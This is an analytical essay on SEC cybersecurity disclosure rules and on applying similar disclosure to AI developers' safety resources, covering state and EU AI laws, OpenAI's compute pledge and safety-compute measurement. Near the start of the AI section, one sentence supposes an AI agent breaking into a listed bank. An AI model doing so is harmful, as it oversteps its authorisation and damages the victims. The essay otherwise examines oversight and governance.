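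### What investors could still learn from a budget

The Gordon-Loeb model weakens the case for comparing the budgets of unlike companies, but it supports comparing a company's budget with its own past budgets. Suppose the retailer cuts its budget by a third, from $3.47 million to $2.31 million, and nothing else changes. Its probability of a breach rises from 8.9% to 12.1%. It saves $1.16 million, but its expected loss rises by $1.56 million, so shareholders are worse off on average. In most years no breach would occur, and shareholders would see only a $1.16 million increase in profits in the accounts.

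Managers can benefit from that delay. If a chief executive's bonus depends on this year's profit, cutting security spending is a fairly safe way to increase the bonus, because the executive may have left before anything goes wrong. A published budget would reveal such a cut while there was still time to ask about it. Disclosures of material costs under Item 303 usually wouldn't reveal it, since most security budgets are too small to affect a large company's results.

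Even when a company has a good explanation for a cut, the figure would be useful because investors would know to ask about it. They would also know to ask about a sudden increase, which could mean that the company has found a serious weakness.

Comparing similar companies would also be more informative than the example of the retailer and the insurer suggests. Two haulage companies of the same size probably run similar dispatch systems and face similar criminals, so a dollar spent on security is likely to buy roughly the same protection at each. If Tolland spends 0.3% of its revenue on security and its closest rivals spend between 0.5% and 0.7%, Tolland may have found a cheaper way to protect itself, but it is at least as likely to be neglecting security. The gap would be a good reason to look more closely.

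Investors who want a benchmark have to rely on surveys. In a 2019 survey of financial companies by Deloitte and FS-ISAC, an industry group for sharing information about threats, respondents spent between 6% and 14% of their technology budgets on security, or 0.2% to 0.9% of revenue. Deloitte also found that the companies that spent more did not necessarily have more mature security programmes. This is what you would expect if some companies got much more security from each dollar than others.

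IANS Research, which advises security chiefs, and the recruitment firm Artico Search survey security budgets every year. In 2025 they found that budgets had grown by an average of 4%, half the previous year's rate. If Tolland had published its budget, an investor could have used this figure to see that its cut of a third was unusual.

These surveys have serious limits as benchmarks. Companies choose whether to take part, and those without a security chief are likely to be missing. Respondents decide for themselves what counts as security spending, and no outsider checks their answers. The published results are averages or ranges, so an investor can't look up a particular company. Mandatory disclosure would solve the problems of participation and anonymity, but companies would still decide for themselves what counts as security spending unless the SEC defined it.

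Publishing budgets could make it somewhat easier for attackers to choose victims, and companies could start spending to match an average. But a yearly total, with a short explanation of any large change, would give investors information that the Item 106 descriptions do not. It would be most useful for following one company over time, moderately useful for comparing close competitors, and nearly useless for ranking the whole market.

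### Spending figures that companies already disclose

The SEC has no general objection to making companies publish what they spend. Since 2001 it has required them to disclose the fees they pay their outside auditor. Under the version of the rule adopted in 2003, a company reports two years of fees in four categories: the audit, closely related work, tax services and everything else.

Audit fees are easy to define because a company pays them to one firm, which invoices for specific services. They are also fairly easy to interpret. An auditor that earns $2 million from auditing a client and $10 million from consulting for it may hesitate to challenge its accounts. Investors can see this potential conflict of interest from the fees without knowing how good the audit was.

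Fees paid to outside security firms would be almost as easy to count, but misleading. A company that employed 200 security specialists might report almost nothing, while one that outsourced the work to a cheap contractor would appear to spend far more. The total would have to include internal costs, which are harder to define.

Environmental spending is a closer comparison. Regulation S-K has long required companies to estimate their material capital spending on environmental control facilities, such as equipment that removes pollutants from a factory's smoke. This spending is also meant to prevent harm, and it can be just as hard to separate from ordinary investment, since a new furnace may be both cleaner and cheaper to run. The SEC required the estimates despite that difficulty, but only for material amounts. A similar limit on security spending would exempt Tolland and most other large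 companies.

Research and development is an even broader category, yet accounting standards require companies to disclose how much of it they record as an expense each year. That became practical because the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules, issued a standard in 1974 that defined research and development and listed activities to include and exclude. Companies still have to judge borderline cases, but investors use the figures. A similar definition of security spending could specify how to treat insurance, shared equipment and cloud contracts. Neither the SEC nor the accounting board had written one when the SEC adopted its cybersecurity rule.

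## How the rule has worked since it took effect

Companies began filing Item 106 descriptions in early 2024, in a new section of the annual report called Item 1C. *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen, 2026) analysed 3,440 of these texts from the first year. The average text had 739 words, and half had between 516 and 925. Companies worth more than $10 billion wrote about 900 words, and those worth less than $10 million wrote about 500. Financial companies and utilities wrote the most. Health care companies wrote a moderate amount, even though they hold sensitive patient data.

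### What companies write under Item 106

The rule produced new information. Haapamäki and Sihvonen used software to sort sentences about cybersecurity by topic and compared Item 1C with the risk factors in the same annual reports.

| Topic | Share of cyber sentences in risk factors | Share in Item 1C |
|---|---|---|
| Material risks | 76.1% | 13.3% |
| Processes for managing risk | 16.2% | 42.6% |
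| Board oversight | 1.0% | 20.4% |
| Management's role | 0.9% | 12.9% |
| Oversight of outside providers | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Other topics | 0.6% | 5.7% |

Companies had written very little about boards and managers in their risk factors, but a third of the sentences in Item 1C are about them. Companies also wrote new text for Item 1C rather than just moving old text there. The median company had 25 sentences on cybersecurity in its risk factors in 2023 and 26 in 2024, plus 29 in Item 1C. The SEC had complained in 2022 that most companies disclosing an incident did not describe their oversight of cyber risk, and the rule succeeded in getting companies to describe it.

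It is harder to judge how much investors learn from the new sentences. To measure padding, the researchers had a language model summarise each text, and the summaries were on average 59% shorter. An earlier study using the same method found 79% for MD&A, the section in which executives explain their results, so Item 1C is less padded. The researchers also counted concrete details such as names, dates, quantities and abbreviations, and found about five per hundred words. This measure is generous because a company can raise its count by mentioning "NIST" or "CISO".

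The count of details combines quantities with names and dates, so it doesn't show how many companies volunteered a figure for security spending or staff. AT&T's first Item 1C, filed in February 2024, shows how a company can describe its resources without giving a figure. AT&T said that its audit committee oversees cyber risk and that a Chief Security Office, led by its chief information security officer, is responsible for security throughout the company. It described the office's staff as "a large team of highly trained security professionals across multiple countries", so an investor can't tell whether the office has 300 people or 3,000.

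Even so, AT&T's disclosure is more specific than the rule's critics feared. A hypothetical maker of mining equipment might write only that it has processes for assessing, identifying and managing material cyber risks, that these are part of its overall risk management, that it uses consultants where appropriate, and that its board receives regular updates. Every clause follows the wording of Item 106 and would be equally true of a company in another industry. An investor who reads AT&T's disclosure at least learns which executive runs security and which committee to ask about it.

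Observers disagree about how common formulaic disclosures are. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Cybersecurity Disclosure Survey of Form 10-K Cybersecurity Disclosures by S&P 100 Cos* (2024) found significant variation among a hundred of the largest US companies, and attributed it to differences in their size, industry and data. By contrast, SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a joint letter to the SEC from five banking associations, described a "notable convergence" in how companies write about their processes, reporting lines and governance. It suggested that some companies had changed their internal processes to match what their peers disclosed.

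The associations gave no measurements, but the larger study offers some support for their claim. Companies tended to write texts similar in length and specificity to those of their closest competitors, even after the researchers allowed for size and industry. This could be imitation, or close competitors may have similar things to report. Because the study covers only what companies write, it doesn't show that they copied each other's defences, which was the more serious fear behind the steering objection in 2022 and 2023.

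More worrying for investors, companies with a history of cyber incidents wrote neither longer nor more specific texts than the rest. The same was true of companies that had reported serious weaknesses in their technology controls. Before the rule, a breach was among the best predictors that a company would say more about cybersecurity. Haapamäki and Sihvonen suggest that the rule set a common minimum, which removed the difference between companies that had been attacked and those that had not. If so, the SEC got the uniformity it wanted, but investors lost a signal they used to have.

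The researchers also interviewed four industry experts, including a finance chief who sits on an audit committee. All four thought companies wrote mainly to comply, which they attributed to fear of lawsuits and the sensitivity of the information. They saw the main benefit inside companies, which now had to document who was responsible for what. The sample is small, and two of the experts worked for or helped govern security vendors. But their account fits the study's finding that companies whose annual reports contained more legal language, a rough sign of exposure to lawsuits, wrote shorter and less specific descriptions.

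### Whether investors react

Haapamäki and Sihvonen tested whether share prices moved more when companies filed longer or more specific Item 1C texts. They looked at the three days around each filing and left out companies that had announced earnings in the same few days, which left 1,204. For each company, they measured how far the share price moved relative to the market, in either direction, and whether investors traded more than usual.

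They found no relation between the reaction and the length, padding or specificity of the text. The result was the same for companies with and without past incidents, and in industries with high and low cyber risk. Analysts' discussions on earnings calls and investors' downloads of the filings also showed little response.

Investors do react to news of attacks. The same researchers cite a review of 45 earlier studies, about three quarters of which found that a company's shares fell significantly after a reported breach. A 2024 study by Gordon and colleagues found that the fall was sharper when the company disclosed the breach in a Form 8-K, though the shares also recovered more strongly afterwards. (Companies probably use Form 8-K for their worst breaches, which would explain at least part of the sharper fall.)

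The lack of a reaction to Item 1C is decent evidence that the descriptions rarely surprise anyone, but they could still be useful. An annual report contains hundreds of pages of other news, which could easily hide a small effect. A pension fund might use the description months later, when it decides how to vote or what to ask the board after an attack. The test also compares the descriptions with one another, so it could miss a benefit that they all share.

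Disclosing a security budget might not move share prices either. If Tolland Freight, the hypothetical haulage company, had announced that it cut its security budget from $9 million to $6 million, its shares would probably not have moved noticeably, since the saving is 0.15% of its revenue. The figure could still have prompted a shareholder to ask why the company made the cut. But anyone who argues for budget disclosure because process descriptions failed to move prices would probably face the same objection about budgets.

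### Incident reports under Item 1.05

Companies started reporting material incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K on 18 December 2023, and some of the first reports confused readers. In January 2024, Microsoft used Item 1.05 to report that state-backed hackers had got into the email accounts of some senior staff. It said the incident had not materially affected its operations and that it had not yet determined whether a material financial impact was likely. Microsoft did not make clear whether it considered the incident material or was reporting it to be safe.

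On 21 May 2024, Erik Gerding, then director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, advised companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had determined to be material. A company that wanted to report any other incident, including one it was still assessing, should use Item 8.01, the part of Form 8-K for voluntary disclosures. If it later decided that the incident was material, it would have to file under Item 1.05 by the usual deadline. Gerding was concerned that investors would mistake minor incidents for serious ones if companies reported both under Item 1.05.

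Companies seem to have followed the advice. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that disclosed incidents on Form 8-K from April 2024 into early 2025, 26 under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05. The banking associations report that Item 1.05 filings fell by more than half in 2025 from the year before, while cyber filings under Item 8.01 since Gerding's statement had reached about 50.

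These are small numbers for a rule that covers more than 8,000 companies, but most victims of cyberattacks don't file with the SEC. Adams and Moore (2025), in *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?*, started with 946 ransomware incidents between 2018 and 2021. After they removed duplicates, non-profits, private companies and foreign firms, 61 public companies remained.

Gerding had asked companies to report immaterial incidents under Item 8.01 instead of Item 1.05, and the shift in filings is what one would expect if they did. Moving those incidents should make the remaining Item 1.05 reports more informative. The banking associations see the shift as evidence that Item 1.05 is unnecessary, because companies are telling investors about incidents without it. Gerding's request is a simpler explanation, and the associations' reading would need evidence that companies also report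 material incidents promptly when they have no deadline. A count of filings can't provide that evidence, and a fall in Item 1.05 filings could even mean that some companies have become too reluctant to call an incident material.

The associations have a better point about confusion. They complain that some companies filed under Item 1.05 while stating that they expected no material impact. Such filings seem contradictory but aren't always, because an incident can be material for reasons that don't appear in the company's accounts. On 12 July 2024, for example, AT&T reported that hackers had copied records of calls and texts by nearly all of its wireless customers from another company's cloud platform. AT&T did not expect the theft to have a material effect on its finances, but a reasonable investor would surely have wanted to know about it.

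AT&T's report also shows how the security exception works. The company learned of the hackers' claim on 19 April and published its report 84 days later, because the Justice Department had twice determined that a delay was warranted. The banking associations consider the exception too narrow and too complex, since a company must explain the incident to the FBI or another agency while still working out what happened. Their complaint about the burden is fair, especially for small companies, but the AT&T case shows that the government can delay a report for months when it sees a reason to.

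The theft of AT&T records from another company's platform took place about two months after AT&T described its audit committee and security office in Item 1C. Investors could not have learned from that description, or from a figure for AT&T's total security spending, that those records were at risk.

The associations also object that criminals use the reporting duty to pressure their victims. In November 2023, for example, the ransomware group ALPHV announced that it had complained to the SEC about MeridianLink, a lending software company it had attacked, for failing to report the attack within four business days. The complaint had no legal basis because the duty to report did not begin until the following month. Still, a threat like this could work on a company that had delayed deciding whether an attack was material and worried that the SEC would agree with the criminals.

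### SolarWinds and inaccurate descriptions

The main case to test what happens when a company describes its security inaccurately began before any company had filed under Item 106.

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. Hackers working for a foreign government compromised its Orion software and used it to get into the systems of many companies and government agencies. The attack became public in December 2020. On 30 October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. According to the summary in NYU SEED's *SolarWinds Corporation*, the agency alleged "long-standing, pervasive, systemic, and material cybersecurity deficiencies" and false statements about them.

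On 18 July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal district court in Manhattan threw out most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. The surviving fraud claims were about a "Security Statement" on the company's website, in which SolarWinds said it enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access to its systems. The SEC alleged that the company's staff knew it routinely did neither. SolarWinds had written the page mainly for customers, but investors could read it too, and the judge found that it could have misled them.

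The judge dismissed the claims based on press releases, blog posts and podcasts because they praised SolarWinds' security in terms too general for an investor to rely on. He also rejected the SEC's argument that poor cybersecurity violated a law requiring companies to keep adequate accounting controls, because he read that law as covering only financial accounting. If the SEC had won that argument, it could have penalised companies directly for weak security. After the ruling, it could win this case only by proving that SolarWinds had described its security falsely.

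A company can get into more trouble for a specific false statement than for a vague one. Suppose a company writes in its Form 10-K that an outside firm tests its systems every year, but it cancelled the contract two years ago. A plaintiff could prove this false with a single invoice file. If the company instead writes that it "devotes significant resources to cybersecurity" after cutting its budget by a third, a plaintiff would struggle to prove the statement false because "significant" doesn't refer to any particular amount. A stated budget of $9 million would be easy to check, which makes the figure useful to investors but also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to leave it out.

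The ruling has limits as a precedent. Engelmayer was deciding whether the case could continue, so he had to assume the SEC's allegations were true. His decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a web page that predated Item 106. But the reasoning should apply at least as well to an Item 106 description, because a company writes its annual report for investors.

The surviving claims never reached trial. On 2 July 2025, the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). On 20 November 2025, they instead asked for the case to be dismissed with prejudice, which bars the SEC from bringing the same claims again. SolarWinds and Brown gave up any related claims against the agency. The SEC did not explain what had changed. Its notice, *SolarWinds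 Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), attributes the decision to "the exercise of its discretion" and adds that the decision does not necessarily reflect the SEC's position on any other case.

In October 2024 the SEC also settled with four companies that the same hackers had reached through SolarWinds' software, over how the companies had described the intrusions. Unisys, a technology services company, paid $4 million after the SEC found that it had presented cyber risk as hypothetical when it knew of break-ins. Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, the commissioners who had voted against the 2023 rule, objected that the agency should treat attacked companies "as victims of a crime, rather than perpetrators of one".

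Enforcement has probably become less likely since then. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* reported that cybersecurity lawyers expected a less aggressive approach under the current chair, Paul Atkins, but still advised their clients to report material incidents accurately and on time. That advice is sensible because a later SEC could bring such cases again. Shareholders can also sue for fraud, and they can still use Engelmayer's reasoning even though the SolarWinds case has ended.

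### Attempts to repeal or narrow the rule

The five banking associations petitioned the SEC on 22 May 2025 to repeal Item 1.05 and the matching requirement for foreign companies, but not Item 106. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) lists responses from the National Association of Manufacturers, the head of a Texas bank, and a group of consumer and privacy organisations including Consumer Reports.

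The associations' main argument was that a public report within four business days can alert the attackers before the authorities have warned other potential victims. Banks already have to report cyber incidents confidentially under at least ten federal requirements meant to help the authorities respond. The risk of alerting attackers is serious, but shareholders, whom the securities laws exist to inform, don't see confidential reports. The associations answer that companies could still tell shareholders under Item 8.01. That item has no deadline, so companies could wait, and slow disclosure was one of the SEC's reasons for writing the rule.

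By April 2026, SIFMA and the other four associations wanted Item 106 repealed as well. They repeated Uyeda's objection that the SEC had singled out cybersecurity, and argued that compliance took time away from security work. They also warned that describing the roles of particular security officers helps criminals impersonate those officers in fraudulent emails.

The associations argue that Item 106 disclosures have become too similar to be useful to investors, and also that they contain enough operational detail to help attackers. These criticisms are in tension, because the more a description resembles everyone else's, the less an attacker can learn from it about a particular company. They could both be true of different companies, or of different sentences in the same filing. The letter gives no example of an attack that used an Item 106 filing.

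If the SEC keeps Item 106, the associations would like it to require only material information about how a company integrates cyber risk into its risk management and strategy, and how its board oversees that risk. Companies would no longer have to describe management's role or list specific processes. This version would restore one part of the draft item that the SEC dropped in 2023, the question of how cyber risk affects business strategy, but not the part about capital allocation.

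The associations also asked for protection from lawsuits over forward-looking statements. A safe harbour already covers many such statements, and the associations want the SEC to confirm that it applies to predictions about an incident's scope, impact and repair. That confirmation would do little to protect a company that misdescribed its current practices, as SolarWinds allegedly did, because the safe harbour covers statements about the future.

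Several SEC officials have expressed similar views. In 2026, Uyeda suggested simplifying Item 106 as part of reforming Regulation S-K, to avoid "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices", according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*. In February 2026, Atkins and the current director of the Division of Corporation Finance, Jim Moloney, criticised disclosure rules that in effect press companies to adopt particular governance practices. Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) reports that both argued for the "minimum effective dose" of regulation, based on financial materiality and adjusted to a company's size.

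Atkins gave a more general test in May 2026, when the SEC proposed to repeal its climate disclosure rules. *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (Newsfile, 2026) lists conditions for a disclosure requirement, including that it stay within the SEC's legal authority, be guided by materiality, and "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior". The last condition is stricter than the SEC's 2023 position because it covers a rule's effect as well as its intention. In 2023, the agency said it did not intend to influence how companies manage cyber risk, but accepted that the rule might do so.

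A budget requirement would have great difficulty passing that test, because publishing the figures would put pressure on companies to match their competitors' spending, and at most large companies the amounts would be financially immaterial. A supporter could reply that a budget is evidence about the risk of a much larger loss, but would still have to explain why the pressure doesn't amount to dictating companies' behaviour.

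The SEC planned to propose wider changes to its disclosure rules in October 2026, under the agenda heading "Rationalization of Disclosure Practices" (Fenwick, *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda*, 2026). Its proposal on executive pay, planned for the same month, came out in November. It would amend six Items of Regulation S-K, but not Item 106. As of early December 2026, the SEC had not proposed to amend or repeal Item 106 or Item 1.05.

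Both therefore remain in force. Because rulemaking takes months, companies whose fiscal year ends in December will almost certainly have to write a fourth round of Item 106 descriptions in early 2027.

If the SEC repealed Item 106, investors would lose the standard description of who manages cyber risk and how. The banking associations themselves point out that the general disclosure rules and the 2011 and 2018 guidance would still apply, so companies would still have to discuss security spending when it is material.

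## Applying the same approach to AI safety resources

Item 106 covers unauthorised events on a company's information systems, and most of AI safety falls outside that definition. An AI developer that files with the SEC must describe how it guards against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. It need not describe how it keeps the model from helping a customer design a biological weapon, because the customer is authorised to log in. Item 1.05, the incident rule, has a similar gap. If an AI agent broke into a listed bank, the bank might have to file under Item 1.05, but the agent's developer probably would not have to if its own systems were unharmed.

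### Which developers file with the SEC

Item 106 applies only to SEC registrants, but these now include most of the largest American AI developers. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have been public for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), listed its shares in June 2026. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in November with the largest share offering on record.

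OpenAI has confidentially filed draft paperwork for an IPO. In June, O'Brien (2026) quoted the company in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* as saying that a listing "may be a while". In late October, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that observers expected it the following year. Until OpenAI goes public, SEC rules do not require it to file an annual report for investors. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu trade in Hong Kong, so the rule does not apply to them either.

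The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee suggested in 2022 that Item 106 also apply to registration statements, the documents companies file before selling new securities. The SEC did not add it to Form S-1, the registration form Anthropic used. Anthropic's first Item 106 description should therefore come with its first annual report, in 2027.

None of these companies has to report safety spending on its own line. Their research and development totals combine spending on safety with spending on making models more capable, and Item 303 covers safety costs only when they are material.

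Anthropic voluntarily disclosed an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that developers track how they allocate computing power, how much of their research AI performs, and how well they oversee AI agents. The estimate covers eight days, and Anthropic decided what to count as safety work.

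Without such figures, outsiders have to use substitutes. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimated safety's share of the research that developers publish and found a marked fall at Anthropic. It acknowledged that the true share may not have changed, because other parts of the company may have begun to publish more. Counting publications also gives a large experiment and a short essay similar weight.

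### What AI laws ask about governance and incidents

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

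Under SB 53, the framework must cover how the developer uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased model weights, and its "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". A developer could satisfy that last item by naming a responsible officer and a review committee. The law does not require the developer to disclose how many people work for the officer or how much computing power they can use.

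Developers report safety incidents to the state rather than to the public. They must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. The office does not release individual reports in response to public records requests, but it will publish anonymised summaries.

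Under SB 53, a complaint about thin resources could also reach the board. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel for employees who reasonably believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. They must also tell their officers and directors about these reports at least once a quarter. But an employee who only thinks the safety team is too small to do its job well might not meet the standard for these reports.

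New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they govern safety, but not how much money, staff or computing power they devote to it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, which they did in 2026. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

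### Resource rules that publish no figure

The European Union has gone further on resources. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and they can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Measure 8.2 of the code's safety and security chapter requires a developer's management body to oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. The measure lists human, financial and computational resources, and access to information and knowledge.

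That list covers everything a safety team could reasonably ask for, and the word "appropriate" ties the amount to the risks of the developer's models. But the measure includes no method for judging what is appropriate, and it does not require a published figure. Signatories describe how they allocate responsibility in a framework they give to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers since August 2026, so the AI Office could ask a signatory to show how it applied Measure 8.2.

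Two rules on financial companies' cybersecurity offer more tested models. New York's regulation, Part 500, covers banks, insurers and other companies that the Department of Financial Services licenses. Since November 2024, a company's senior governing body, usually the board, has had to confirm that management "has allocated sufficient resources to implement and maintain an effective cybersecurity program". Every April, the company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must sign a statement to the department, either certifying that the company materially complied with the regulation in the previous year or admitting that it did not. The company must keep supporting records for five years.

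If Tolland Freight had been a New York insurer, its directors would have had to confirm that $6 million was enough after management cut the budget from $9 million. The public would still not have seen either number. But the directors would have had a reason to ask about the cut, and the regulator could have asked for the evidence behind their confirmation.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial companies since January 2025. Article 5 requires the management body, the people who run the company, to "allocate and periodically review the appropriate budget" for digital resilience, including staff training. This makes it harder for directors to claim that they never knew the amount. Under Part 500, managers set the budget and directors check it, which separates the two roles more clearly.

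Neither rule defines "sufficient" or "appropriate" by a percentage, so supervisors have to judge each company. They can do this partly because they inspect many similar companies and compare their budgets privately. Regulators of AI developers have only a handful of companies to compare, and those companies are still working out which safety methods work.

### A clause modelled on Item 106

A disclosure rule could borrow the structure of Item 106 and the attention to sufficiency in Part 500. A short version might read:

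> (a) A developer must describe how it decides what money, staff and computing power to devote to making its AI models safe, or state that it has no process for deciding this.
>
> (b) The description must cover:
>
> (1) which person or committee sets these resources, and how often;
>
> (2) how that person or committee judges whether the resources are sufficient, including any measure used;
>
> (3) who may object that they are insufficient, and whether an objector can go to the board without management's consent;
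>
> (4) how and when the board learns of a shortfall, including any failure to provide resources that the developer has publicly promised.
>
> (c) The developer must state whether anyone made an objection described in (b)(3) during the year, and whether the board changed the allocation as a result.

The clause differs from Item 106 in two places. Paragraph (a) requires a developer that has no process to say so, as several commenters wanted the SEC to require for cybersecurity. Paragraph (c) requires a developer to disclose whether anyone has used its procedure for objections, so even if the developer describes an excellent procedure, readers would learn if nobody had ever used it.

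Anthropic's structure shows why the clause requires a company to say who can object. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust of financially disinterested people who will generally elect a majority of the board. A company controlled by the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters submitted to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like a good governance body rather than a safety body. From an answer to paragraph (b), readers would learn which of these people can raise the safety budget when the head of safety asks for more.

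A developer could publish its answers in the framework that SB 53 already requires. California would have to amend the law to require this, but a developer could do it voluntarily with little extra work.

### Two developers with the same description

Suppose two invented developers, Harrow and Penhale, both publish this answer. The chief executive sets safety resources every quarter on the advice of the head of safety. The board's safety committee uses the latest risk assessment to judge whether those resources are sufficient. The head of safety can object directly to the committee, which would learn of any shortfall at its next meeting. Nobody objected this year.

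Every sentence is true of both companies.

| | Harrow | Penhale |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for research and development, per quarter | 100 million chip-hours | 100 million chip-hours |
| Part used for safety | 12 million chip-hours | 1 million chip-hours |
| Safety researchers | 150 | 20 |
| Objections to the board | None | None |

Penhale's head of safety may have stopped asking because the chief executive always refuses and the committee always agrees with the chief executive. Paragraph (c) would not reveal this, because there would be no objection to record. If Penhale then doubled its research computing to 200 million chip-hours and left safety at 1 million, the safety share would fall from 1% to 0.5%, and the company could publish the same answer again.

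Penhale could have a low safety share without being reckless. Its models may be much less capable than Harrow's, or it may rely on safety methods that Harrow developed and published. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts on this kind of borrowing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he argues that other companies can adopt safety techniques once one developer has published them. A company that borrows all its safety methods will have a low safety share, and so will a company that ignores safety. An outsider who saw the table would know to ask which description fits Penhale, but would have no reason to ask after seeing only the published answer.

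### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to give the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike led the team.

Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised computing power and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. His sources also said the company had never made clear how it would calculate the 20%.

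The wording of OpenAI's promise left plenty of room for disagreement. Twenty percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 is a fixed amount, but its total was growing fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing grows about threefold a year. If its capacity had grown at that rate, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been about 7% of capacity after one year and about 2% after two. The promise also did not specify whether the team would receive an equal portion each year or most of it near the end.

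In the summer of 2024, after five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the commitment, chief executive Sam Altman described it as a commitment to give at least 20% of the company's computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". That version also counts work outside the dissolved team, which could include testing a product before release. OpenAI might have met Altman's version without giving the original team what its members expected. Outsiders could not check either version, because the company had not published a record of how it used its computing power.

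The model clause would have helped somewhat. Paragraph (b)(4) would have required OpenAI to explain how its board learned about a failure to provide promised resources, and Leike's complaints might have counted as objections under paragraph (c). But OpenAI could have answered that it was on schedule to deliver the computing power by 2027. To test that answer, a reader would have needed to know how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much it had given the team since.

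### Help to attackers and competitors

The objection that disclosure helps attackers was weak when applied to a single total for security spending, and it is weaker when applied to a total for AI safety resources. Somebody who wants a model's help with a weapon needs a way around its safeguards, and knowing that the developer devotes 6% of its research computing to safety does not provide one. A low figure could persuade an attacker to try that developer's model first, but attackers can already test several public models in an afternoon to find one whose safeguards fail.

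A detailed breakdown would be riskier. If a developer disclosed that it had stopped funding its filter for biological questions, people trying to misuse its model would know which safeguard to target. A rule could avoid most of this danger by requiring only a few broad categories.

AI developers worry more about competitors. Anthropic gave the research organisation METR confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and kept the right to redact what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

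That concern applies mainly to research methods and results. Still, a full account of how a developer divides its computing power would show rivals how heavily it is investing in its next model. Anthropic evidently considered the broad shares of its computing power safe to publish, since it released its safety estimate before METR's assessment came out.

### Finding a usable measure

The SEC declined to require measurements of cyber risk, partly because nobody had identified a suitable one. Computing power is a better candidate for a required measurement than a security budget because it comes in physical units. A developer can log how many hours each chip runs and for which job. It then has to convert those hours into a common unit, since a new chip does more work per hour than an old one.

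Deciding which jobs count as safety is much harder. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a model follow instructions more reliably. The model becomes less likely to do something dangerous that nobody asked for, and customers will also pay more for it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count this as capabilities research, because their definition includes anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. They admit that the boundary is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases. A developer writing its own definition would probably count the instruction-following work as safety.

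Even with the categories settled, the choice of denominator can change the result. Dean and Larsen give an example of a developer's allocation:

| Use of computing power | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the developer then trains on the data | 2% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% |
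| Idle | 7% |

Suppose all of the "other" research is safety work. The developer could report that safety takes 4% of its computing power, or 8% if it also counts misuse filters as safety work. It could also report 6%, as a share of research computing alone. All three figures would be accurate. Anthropic's estimate of 6% is a share of research and development computing, so it isn't comparable to a rival's share of all computing power or to OpenAI's 20%.

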